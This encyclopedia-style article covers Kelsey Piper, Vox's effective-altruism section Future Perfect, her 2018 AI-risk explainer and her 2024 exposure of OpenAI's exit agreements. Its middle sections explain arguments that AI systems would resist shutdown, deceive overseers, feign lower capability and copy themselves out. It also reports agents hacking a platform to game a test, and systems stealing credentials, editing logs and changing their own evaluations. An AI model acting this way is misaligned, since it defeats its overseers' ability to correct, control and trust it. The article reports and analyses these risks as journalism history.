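# Kelsey Piper, Vox's Future Perfect and sympathetic journalism on AI risk

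## How Vox came to run a section based on effective altruism

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that covers the world through the ideas of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members have worked mostly on global health and poverty, the treatment of farm animals, and catastrophes that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. The last group includes AI risk, which here means the danger that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work to reduce that danger, many of whom have ties to EA.

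Ezra Klein, Matthew Yglesias and Melissa Bell started Vox in 2014 to explain the news as well as report it. Its typical article is the explainer, which answers a newcomer's questions about a subject instead of reporting a new event. Kelsey Piper, who had roots in the effective altruism movement, joined for the launch of Future Perfect, a section created by a grant. Within the section's first months, she wrote one of the best-known explainers of AI risk. In 2024, still at Future Perfect, she exposed the exit agreements that kept former staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from criticising it.

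### The Rockefeller grant

Klein and his colleague Dylan Matthews had argued about the idea for years before anyone funded it. When they covered Senate procedure together at the *Washington Post*, Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would reply that if importance were the test, they would write only about malaria. Piper told this story in *Future Perfect*, a talk at the movement's EA Global conference in October 2019. She also said that at the 2018 EA Global in San Francisco, Matthews was telling people that the Rockefeller Foundation had just given Vox a grant to step back from the news cycle and try something different.

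The foundation wanted more room for important subjects outside the daily news, but had not asked for a section on effective altruism. Piper told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, a podcast episode from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that Rockefeller gave the team very little editorial direction. Matthews and Klein chose the EA angle because both were sympathetic to the movement and had written about it before.

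Future Perfect opened on 15 October 2018 with a web section, a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported that morning that the section had $380,000 in funding over 14 months. Matthews, a senior correspondent, and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, led the section. Klein, who had moved from editor-in-chief to editor-at-large a year earlier, was not on its staff but contributed an interview with Bill Gates for launch day. As lead writer, Matthews set out the section's mission in *Future perfect, explained* (2018). Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025) repeats the question behind that mission: what would the team cover if its only instruction was to write about "the most important stuff in the world", especially the part that few others covered?

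Rockefeller, which funded the section, gave a narrower reason for it. Its spokesperson, Matt Herrick, told Nieman Lab that lifting large numbers of people out of poverty would take big, bold ideas, that wealthy people and organisations were stepping forward to bet on them, and that the Vox project would explore the social impact of their efforts. Matthews talked instead about subjects that traditional news sections neglected, such as animal welfare. The section covered factory farms as well as poverty and, within a few months, AI risk.

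Piper said in her talk that the grant paid for hiring a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and for moving Matthews from the politics beat to Future Perfect full-time. It came to about $27,000 a month, a modest sum for that many salaries.

The other two writers at launch were Abby Higgins and Piper, who had not worked in journalism before. Piper had founded and run the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, and for years she had written a blog, The Unit of Caring. After graduating in 2016 she headed the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruitment company for software engineers. She told Wiblin and Harris that she joined Vox "for EA reasons", because it seemed one of the best ways she could improve the world. She also credited the team's openness to hiring people from the movement for much of what she liked about the section. About four months into the job, she made a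 stronger claim about AI coverage, saying she was not sure a newsroom's AI department would do anything good if it was set up without hiring for a background in the EA community.

### How a story got written

In the same interview, Piper said that on most days she sent her editor about three story ideas. The editor, who she thought had better instincts for what a Vox audience would like, picked one or two. Piper then emailed researchers, made calls, wrote the piece and tried to file it before going home, while she and the editor were still trading edits on the previous day's story. The goal was to publish something every working day, but some stories took longer and a fair number fell through, so she published about four a week. In October 2019 she said she wrote three or four a week, or five in a busy one, which was slightly slower than the rest of Vox because the section had more to cover.

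Some of the story ideas came straight from the movement. Piper watched the EA forums, a chat server and Facebook groups for things that people seemed confused about, because she thought their confusion made a good story. She also checked the news, particularly for what big philanthropists such as Gates and Jeff Bezos were doing, and looked through new research in development economics and health. Single studies were the easiest to write up, since their authors were usually happy to check her understanding.

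The writing followed Vox's house method. A writer imagines a smart reader with no background and answers the questions that reader would ask, in order: why should I care, why doesn't the obvious solution work, and what about the thing I heard somewhere? If the reporting overturned her first view of a subject, Piper could take another day and lead the reader through the change of mind, or drop the story. The method suits subjects that need a lot of background explanation, such as AI risk. It also leaves a great deal to the writer's judgment, because choosing which questions a newcomer would ask determines which objections get an answer.

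For one early article, Piper called researchers at Faunalytics and Animal Charity Evaluators, two organisations that study how to help farm animals, to ask which methods had evidence behind them. They told her that campaigns aimed at companies were succeeding on a large scale, but that there was little evidence for handing out leaflets or otherwise persuading individuals to give up meat. She wrote this up for general readers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her for the podcast and whose own work was close to the field, called the article the best thing he had seen on the topic.

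Future Perfect did not formally depend on traffic. It had no page-view targets, unlike many departments at Vox. Vox sold advertising on the section's articles, but the grant covered the section's costs, so the advertising income was extra money for the main business and the section did not depend on it. Piper thought this made a real difference. Her most-read article in the first months was "Billionaires Don't Run for President", which appeared the day Howard Schultz announced a possible run. She stood by it, but she pointed out that an explanation of the research on skills training in poor countries would never get that response.

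In her 2019 talk, Piper said that articles on global health and development rarely reached more than some 10,000 loyal readers, while a piece on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days and AI did "pretty well". Without grants, she said, Vox planned to keep the writers but would probably have shifted them away from the stories that performed badly and towards AI and plant-based meat. The grant therefore seems to have protected coverage of poverty much more than coverage of AI. Readers' interest in AI is evidence against the suspicion that donors bought Vox's early coverage of it, although the grant did pay for the hiring that brought in the person who wrote it.

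### Keeping the movement's name off the door

Piper told the EA Global audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists and were doing Future Perfect because they thought it could do a lot of good, but that it was "not an EA project". She meant that the section started from the movement's view of what matters, much as a sports desk assumes its readers care about sport, and then did journalism. It would send readers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on, as long as GiveWell deserved it. If GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, she said, Vox would cover that in detail.

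Both Vox and the effective altruism movement had reasons to avoid a name like "Effective Altruism Vox". People in the movement worried about being represented by a publication they did not control, because millions of readers might first learn about EA from a Vox article and mistake its errors for the movement's views. Vox did not want to promise that it would choose articles by how much good they did. A separate name let its writers choose and judge stories without direction from funders, owners or subjects. Wiblin also worried that Vox's liberal reputation would lead readers to see EA as partisan. Piper answered that the separate branding left the movement free to present itself however it liked. In October 2019 she admitted that the separation had only partly worked, since many people still connected the two.

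She also said the section would "probably not" take funding directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, or from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker. Such a grant would make it harder for readers, and possibly for the writers, to feel that the section was free to publish whatever its writers thought.

In the rest of the talk, Piper made clear that the independence she claimed was from instructions, and said openly that she shared the movement's outlook. She invited the audience to email her story ideas and, when she said the section needed more writers, told them that Vox would take their money. As evidence that the work was doing good, she cited about $250,000 donated through GiveWell in 2018 by people who named Vox as their reason, and noted that the section had existed for only the last months of that year. On AI, she wanted to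 stay in tune with the movement's opinion about whether publicity helped. She worried that press coverage would teach people a simple story, in which tech companies are about to do something stupid and regulation will stop them. The harder story was that anyone who builds advanced AI, including governments and nonprofits, will run into technical problems that even strict-looking rules may not solve. She asked listeners to write to her if an article seemed to do more harm than good.

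### Funders, staff and owners since 2019

Rockefeller did not renew its funding. According to Piper, the foundation was not especially unhappy, but the section was a stretch from what it normally funded. *Future Perfect*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists the major donors after that as James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023). Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also made a grant to Vox before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

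Animal Charity Evaluators stands out in that list because Piper had relied on its staff for the article about farm-animal campaigns about a year before it became a funder. It also has roots in EA, so the limit she set in 2019, which named two organisations, did not exclude all money from groups close to the movement. Vox disclosed the charity's support in the notes to a *Future Perfect* podcast episode about whether new technology could help people stop eating meat.

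This money paid for more staff. In February 2019 the section had two writers, and Sigal Samuel was about to join from *The Atlantic*. It advertised three one-year fellowships in July 2021, and according to the EA Forum entry, the team grew from four people that September to nine in August 2022. The two people who most shaped the section early on have since left. By August 2025 Piper had become a staff writer at the online magazine The Argument, and Matthews has moved to a grantmaker. Bryan Walsh, one of the nine team members in 2022, wrote the section's annual list of influential people in November 2025. The list's main subjects include the risks and benefits of AI.

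Vox as a whole gets its income from advertising, paid membership and philanthropic grants, according to the July 2026 version of its ethics page (Vox, 2026). Vox promises that funders do not affect its editorial independence and that it will disclose any current grant or investment relationship with a company it writes about. It promises to disclose other conflicts of interest, such as a writer's family ties or political activity, "when editorially appropriate".

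In May 2026 James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems agreed to buy Vox, *New York Magazine* and the Vox Media Podcast Network, which together made up about half of Vox Media. Neither side disclosed the price, but Fortune (2026), citing the *New York Times*, put it at more than $300 million. Lupa Systems (2026) announced on 8 July that the purchase was complete. The three businesses now form a Lupa subsidiary that keeps the Vox Media name and its chief executive, Jim Bankoff.

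Six weeks later Vox laid off four employees. Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*, reported that editor-in-chief Swati Sharma told staff the site would concentrate on changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. A source told Katz that the cuts had nothing to do with the change of owner. AI and philanthropy are not named among the five areas, but Future Perfect covers a wide enough range of subjects that it could fit under several of them.

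## How the explainers make the case for AI risk

### Matthews's objection and his change of mind

Three years before Future Perfect opened, Dylan Matthews, who became its lead writer, attacked the case for AI risk. He had spent the weekend of 31 July 2015 at EA Global, on Google's campus in Mountain View. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised the effective altruism movement's record on poverty and factory farming, but complained that it was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews thought this conclusion suited a movement that was very white, very male and full of tech workers.

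Matthews's sharpest argument in the Vox article was against the attendees' arithmetic. They granted that any one effort might have only a tiny chance of reducing AI risk. But 10^52 people might exist in the future, they said, so even a tiny improvement in humanity's odds would save more lives than fighting poverty ever could. Matthews replied by imagining a wizard who says humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. Even if the odds that he is right are one in 10^20, multiplying them by 10^52 future people gives an expected 10^32 lives saved, so by the attendees' reasoning you should pay him. The same reasoning can justify almost anything, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Pascal's Mugging.

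The best-known reply to Matthews, *Figure/Ground Illusions* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), disputed the claim that AI was taking over the movement but did not address the wizard. Of 813 effective altruists in a recent survey, 77 had given to the main AI risk charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Global poverty ranked first among ten areas of concern and AI fifth, even though websites about AI risk had done the most to publicise the survey. Alexander suspected that AI looked dominant only because everyone else ignored it. One of his readers pointed out that "taking over" describes a trend, which a single survey cannot refute, and Alexander agreed that he had only one year of data. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by several people in the movement, was more conciliatory and recommended taking Matthews's criticisms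 seriously.

Other effective altruists did respond to the arithmetic, arguing that the wizard is a problem only when the probability is absurdly small. Matthews's reasons to be unsure about AI did not justify putting the odds as low as one in 10^20. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has perhaps one chance in several million of swinging the result, and few people think that makes volunteering irrational. This is a good answer, but the defenders then have to show that the danger from AI is reasonably likely.

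By early 2019 Matthews had said publicly that he now took the problem seriously. He fully retracted his earlier view in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He blamed his assumption that, if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also blamed his distrust of anything that sounded like futurism. Some of the people he met that weekend later did important work in AI, including Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude.

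Matthews retracted his dismissal of the idea that AI might matter enormously. He did not retract his argument about the wizard, and he had no need to, since nobody has to multiply by 10^52 once the probability is substantial. His evidence is mostly about forecasting how fast AI would improve. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of his post accepted that the AI safety community had been right about progress, but thought that whether it had done much about the risk was a separate debate. Matthews now works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a disinterested outsider.

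### The argument of the 2018 explainer

Kelsey Piper's explainer *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* appeared on Vox on 21 December 2018. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she had several weeks to write it and several more to revise it, far longer than she usually got for an article. Her editor began by writing down about ten questions that a smart person might ask after hearing only that effective altruists worry about AI. The published article answers nine of them in more than 5,000 words.

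Piper starts with the fact that learning systems already pursue whatever their designers measure, which may differ from what the designers want. Researchers who wanted simulated creatures to jump scored them on how high their feet rose above the ground, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A system playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear and used it to raise its score.

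Piper then argues that such systems will become much more capable. Programmers used to write separate rules for chess, vision and language, but by 2018 the same learning methods could handle all three. Many methods that had seemed useless worked well once they had enough computing power, and the price of computing was still falling about tenfold every decade. Piper adds that an AI good at engineering might build a better AI, which would build a better one still, and that this "recursive self-improvement" would speed up progress.

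The step from odd behaviour to danger comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2009 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A chess program's goal is to win. More computing power would let it consider more moves, so acquiring that power serves the goal. Being switched off in the middle of a game would stop it from winning, so it would prevent this if it could, even if nobody had built in a desire to survive and it hated no one.

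Piper's conclusion is much milder than her opening, where she warned that carelessly deployed AI "could end all life on earth". (In a later version of the article, this became "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future".) By the end she asks only that people do their "homework" by funding safety research now. That helps her argument, since a danger can be worth studying without being likely. But it also lets her avoid saying how likely extinction is, the question Matthews's critics had left open. She does write that most experts in the field think AI poses a much larger risk of extinction than climate change, but the reason she gives is that climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, which is little evidence of how likely AI is to do so.

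### "Why couldn't we just shut off a computer?"

The fifth question is the one most newcomers ask, and Piper's answer has three parts.

Piper first argues that an AI system might deceive people. A smart system could predict that people would turn it off if it made them nervous, so it would try not to alarm them. If asked about its intentions, it would give the answer least likely to get it shut down. A system not yet able to do this might pretend to be less capable than it was, so that researchers would give it more time, computing power and data. People might therefore miss the right moment to switch it off.

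She then argues that developers have good reasons to connect a system to the internet, which supplies training data and ways to make money. Once connected, the system could email copies of itself elsewhere or break into other computers, so turning off one machine would not stop it.

Piper agrees with sceptics that connecting it in the first place is probably a terrible idea, but she expects someone to do so anyway. Companies, nonprofits and governments are all working on AI, and although some will be careful, everyone is "at the mercy of the least cautious actor".

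The part about deception depends on Omohundro's argument. A system with no goal that a shutdown would frustrate has no reason to deceive anyone, so a reader who rejected his argument two questions earlier has no reason to accept this one. The point about competition doesn't depend on his argument, because a careless developer can cause harm with a system that has no drive to preserve itself. The point about copying is harder to judge. Piper does not ask what the copies would run on, and the largest models now need specialised hardware that few computers have. Escape is therefore harder than emailing a file, although a system that broke into a data centre would have the hardware it needed.

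### What Piper played up and what she played down

Many earlier arguments for AI risk relied on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she thought this quite likely, but she did not want readers who found it far-fetched to conclude that they had nothing to worry about. Her alternative argument was that current techniques fail in visible ways, and "scaling them up will mean scaling up the failure modes". She thought Matthews had found this version compelling and had not seen it before.

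It also let her connect AI risk to complaints that Vox readers already took seriously. If a court uses software trained on biased criminal justice records to predict who will reoffend, the predictions will probably be biased too. Piper had come to see such cases as part of the same problem as game-playing systems that cheat, because in both the system does what people told it to do but not what they wanted. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the court software is weak evidence for the claim about scaling, because its fault comes from its data and a more powerful version need not be more biased. Most of the support for that claim comes from the game-playing systems, since a system that searches harder for a high score will find more ways of getting one without doing the job.

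Piper also chose carefully whose worries to cite. To answer the common objection that AI risk was a fantasy of Silicon Valley people who believed they would save or destroy the world, she stressed university researchers such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and cited Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control eventually. Yet the first two people named in her article are Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. A *Prospect* article about Russell's lectures quoted the same warnings from both men and said there was no particular reason to give them much credence, since neither was an expert in AI.

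Finally, she tried to make AI sound as "un-sexy as possible". If journalists describe AI as the most powerful technology in history, governments and companies may race to get it first. Piper preferred to say that a badly understood system would benefit nobody, including its creators. But her article could still encourage someone inclined to race. In her answer to the eighth question, she writes that success could bring "decades or centuries of technological innovation all at once", and quotes the AI company DeepMind on how widely beneficial its work could be.

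### From today's faults to extinction

The explainer's largest and weakest step is from a program that exploits a bug in an Atari game to a system that threatens humanity. Such a system would need goals that extend beyond its task, enough understanding of people to plan against them, and the means to defeat them. Piper gives the example of a system whose goal is to estimate a number as confidently as possible. It calculates that it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers, and releases a biological weapon to get them. The example assumes that the system can make and release such a weapon, which is a large part of what a skeptic would want her to show.

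Matthews had questioned this point in 2015. He doubted that intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, and asked why an AI could not remain a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own. Defenders replied that humans gained their power over other animals through intelligence, and that even an obedient AI that powerful would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. The second reply is persuasive, but it describes a different danger from the one in Piper's article, where the machine is out of control.

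Piper gives the sceptics some space and then suggests that the two sides "might not disagree as profoundly as you would think". Her example is Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to work on precautions. LeCun did agree with her about research, but he disagreed about how likely the threat was, which is where her article most needed support.

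Later events have strengthened the middle of her argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The creatures that grew into poles had also pursued a score, but these agents broke into another company's computers to get theirs. Piper's prediction that the failures would grow with the systems looks much more plausible than it did in 2018. The remaining steps from such failures to extinction still depend on argument, because nobody has seen an AI system hold out against people determined to stop it.

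### How publicity was supposed to help

Piper thought the article could have a modest effect. She asked Wiblin and Harris to imagine someone telling friends and family that they had decided to work on AI safety. The friends and family might react as they would to a plan to make organ donation safer, or they might hear "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She thought the difference mattered to many people choosing a career, and that an article read by sympathetic non-experts could make the friendlier reaction more common. She was unsure about benefits beyond that, including whether the public would gain anything from learning how OpenAI's approach differed from MIRI's.

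Some effective altruists doubted that short articles could do even this much good. The Centre for Effective Altruism had promoted a "fidelity model", which holds that complex ideas lose their meaning when simplified for a wide audience, so it is better to spread them through formats with room for detail, such as long podcasts. Piper largely agreed. She said that few complicated ideas stay with anyone after a single 2,000-word article, but that an article can interest readers enough to seek out the longer explanation. When Wiblin suggested publishing half as many articles at twice the length, she answered that Vox considered frequent publication essential for keeping readers engaged.

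Piper also thought publicity could do harm. It could start a race, and it could spread the simple story about regulating tech companies that had troubled her in her 2019 talk. She feared that if that story caught on and the rules then failed, the movement would have used up public goodwill on the wrong message.

There is very little evidence on which of these effects occurred. The huge readership and GiveWell donations that Piper reported in that talk concerned plant-based meat and global poverty, not AI. She said some people had told her the AI explainer gave them something clear to point to. The *EA Handbook* (2020) included it as an introduction to the subject, but that made it teaching material for people already interested in EA, whereas Piper had hoped to reach their families and friends.

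In the closest thing to a test of such writing, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts to 28 machine-learning researchers, a different audience from Piper's. The researchers preferred technical pieces by their peers and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on extinction. Piper's article was not among the texts named, though its reliance on working systems is the kind of thing these readers wanted. Several people pointed out in the discussion that the favourite, a series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, barely mentioned existential risk. A writer who plays down the frightening part may therefore win readers' approval without changing their minds about it.

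A better test would be easy to run, and Alexander had already designed one for *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He used readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay about whether the universe is a simulation, and he removed anything that identified the authors. Nobody seems to have tested Piper's explainer this way.

### From Vox to The Argument

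Much of the explainer's description of AI is now out of date. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts, which language models now do routinely. She cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on technical AI safety, and the field is now many times larger. She advised keeping powerful systems off the internet, but companies connected them for commercial reasons, as she had expected. OpenAI, which she introduced as a nonprofit less than three years old, is one of the two companies her latest warning focuses on.

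In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, published in The Argument in September 2026, Piper no longer relies on examples from Atari games. She opens with AI systems that have stolen credentials, edited their own logs to hide what they did, and taken over the computers they ran on in order to change the tests meant to assess them. She then says that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of their research to such systems. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. There are not enough people to check the work of hundreds of thousands of AI agents, so the humans in charge would be reading reports that an AI had written about other AIs.

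Piper's main subjects are now recursive self-improvement, which in 2018 was a "mind-bending scenario", and speed, which she once kept in the background for fear of losing readers. She uses the labs' plans to explain *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She argues that if models got only somewhat better each year, there would be time to adapt and pass laws. In her view, the danger comes from research speeding up until two years of work takes two weeks and people can't follow it.

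Piper's evidence has also changed since 2018, when she asked readers to follow an argument about what goal-driven systems would do. She now mostly quotes companies about their plans, which is easier to check and harder to dismiss as science fiction. But companies may not achieve what they plan, and those raising money have reason to make their plans sound ambitious. Piper's dates are also slightly inconsistent. She writes that the plan is for "next spring", which would be 2027, but then quotes OpenAI as aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

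Piper has changed her mind most clearly about what the public should hear. She now thinks most people have no idea what the labs are planning and would try to stop them if they did. Her article's subtitle says that "we should regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god". The article still includes the technical difficulty she wanted readers to understand in 2019, since she objects that people will be unable to supervise the work. But someone who reads only the subtitle will get the simple story she used to warn against.

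## How the OpenAI exit agreements were exposed in 2024

In 2024 Piper reported on the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing employees to sign, more than two years before she warned about the company's plans to automate its research. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could talk. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that week, as did Jan Leike, who had led the company's superalignment team with him. The team worked on the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November, though he later said he regretted it.

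Sutskever's farewell message was warm about OpenAI, while Leike's said only "I resigned." On 17 May, Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). Until then, outsiders could only guess whether OpenAI had forced the two men out or they had left in protest, because former employees would not talk. That same day, Piper (2024) reported a reason for this silence in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. People who left OpenAI had to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise it for the rest of their lives.

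### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion, and its staff often expected most of their pay to come as equity. Vested equity is a share in a company that an employee has already earned. People in the technology industry regard it much like salary already in the bank, but OpenAI's exit process made it conditional.

A separate holding company managed the equity. Under its rules, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Such a release is usually a promise not to sue a former employer, but OpenAI's also included a non-disparagement agreement, an indefinite promise not to criticise the company. Another clause required signers to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who broke the agreement became liable for all the damages OpenAI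 might suffer and, according to Piper, could also lose the equity.

A contract normally gives each side something, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI asked departing employees for lifelong silence and in return only let them keep what they had already earned.

Piper's second article for Vox described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days instead of 60. One departing employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Piper asked four experts in employment law about this, and one of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

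After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. Unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so he would have kept his equity but had almost no way to sell it.

Suppose a researcher leaves with vested equity worth $2 million. If she signs, she keeps it and can hope to sell it, but she can never criticise OpenAI or tell anyone that she agreed not to. If she refuses, she may lose it all, or keep it but be unable to sell it. Even if she thinks there is only a one in four chance that OpenAI will cancel the equity, refusing costs her $500,000 on average, and she may have a week to decide. A colleague with no complaints about OpenAI gives up very little by signing, so he signs too. Both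 stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell which of them had complaints.

OpenAI's threat to cancel equity could work without being carried out. The secrecy clause also stopped departing employees from warning new recruits and remaining colleagues, who might otherwise have avoided the threat.

### Six days in May

OpenAI did not answer Piper's request for comment in time for the first article. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people left without signing an exit agreement. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

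Altman apologised on X the next day, 18 May. He agreed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and promised that it never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the company was already changing the papers. In an internal message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for its having lasted so long.

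Piper's second article appeared on 22 May, with copies of the documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered questions about the agreements at OpenAI's weekly staff meeting the same day. By that evening OpenAI had sent Piper a fuller statement, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return. The company said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

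On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past staff.

Piper called the new statement a huge step forward from Altman's apology. She also pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let people sell their shares if they refused to sign or criticised the company.

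### Whether Altman knew

Three sets of papers in the second article carried the signatures of OpenAI executives.

| Who signed | Paper | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Vested equity vanishes without a signed release within 60 days; the company may cut a dismissed employee's equity to zero and decide who can sell |
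| Jason Kwon, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | Separation letter | A leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Lifelong silence in return for equity already vested |

These papers and the emails to departing employees prove that OpenAI had the powers Piper described and that its staff used them to press people to sign. They also prove that Altman formally approved those powers about a year before he said he had not known what was happening. But they do not prove that he had read the clauses. Chief executives sign long legal documents that others draft, and some surely rely on a lawyer's summary.

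Piper was fairly careful about what the executives knew. She wrote that the documents "complicate" their claim of ignorance and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed such papers without realising. Gizmodo and Quartz both ran a sentence saying the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know", which is a stronger conclusion than a signature can support. The separation letter is harder to explain away than the incorporation documents because it stated the condition to departing employees in plain language, and it counts against Kwon and Yoon more than against Altman.

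Vox asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused and promised to do better, but did not answer the question. OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the papers he had signed. The company therefore left his denial unexplained and did not dispel the suspicion that it was false.

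Piper also suggested that the affair might show what the old board had meant in November 2023, when it fired Altman for being "not consistently candid". Her article contains no evidence that the board had the exit agreements in mind.

Later accusations have been more direct. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, submitted a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He accused Altman of lying to staff about his knowledge of the agreements and his involvement in them. This is a serious accusation for a former insider to make in court, but it is still his word against Altman's. *The OpenAI Files*, published by two watchdog groups in June 2025, included the exit agreements among other complaints about OpenAI's leadership. It drew largely on reporting that was already public, so it adds little independent support on this point.

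When the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer named four witnesses who he said had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. They included Sutskever and two members of the board that had fired Altman. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, the Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with OpenAI in under two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), after the defence argued that Musk had sued too late. A verdict on those grounds does not settle whether Altman was truthful about the exit papers.

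### How Piper got the documents

Piper has described how she reported the story but has not said who gave her the documents. For the first article, she had seen the agreement and talked to people close to the company. For the second, she had hundreds of pages of documents, including emails between former employees and OpenAI. Any source who had signed the agreement was breaking it by showing it to her, so being named could have had worse consequences than embarrassment. Vox published the most important documents, so readers could check the wording without relying on Piper or her sources.

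In a note at the end of the second article, Piper listed three moments that had surprised her. First, she noticed that the "consideration" in the contract was equity the person had already earned. Then she compared the two sets of papers sent to the man who had hired a lawyer, and saw that OpenAI had changed its threat instead of defending the original one. Those papers led her to the incorporation documents. She checked the last page to see who had approved them and found three signatures, all Altman's. It was a Sunday night, and she messaged her boss to ask for a call.

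Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known person in the story, did not need anonymity because he had refused to sign the exit agreement and was not bound by its secrecy clause. He had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly once AI became generally smarter than people, and he could confirm in public that he had given up what was likely to become a huge sum of money. His account and OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's equity may both be true, though they seem to conflict. He left expecting to lose his share, and OpenAI said only after the story broke that people who had not signed would keep theirs. Neither article identifies him as a source of the documents. Piper's ties to the AI safety community may have helped persuade others to talk, but Kokotajlo's refusal had already shown outsiders that the agreement existed.

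### The dispute over who was free to speak

Within about a week of OpenAI's promise, some people doubted that the company had kept it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed the exit agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The list included people in senior roles at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and the post argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate a company they were legally unable to criticise.

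The post proposed a remedy based on "warrant canaries", notices some companies publish to say they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company takes its notice down if such a demand arrives. Former staff who were free to speak could say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. Several people came forward, and three of those on the list turned out never to have signed.

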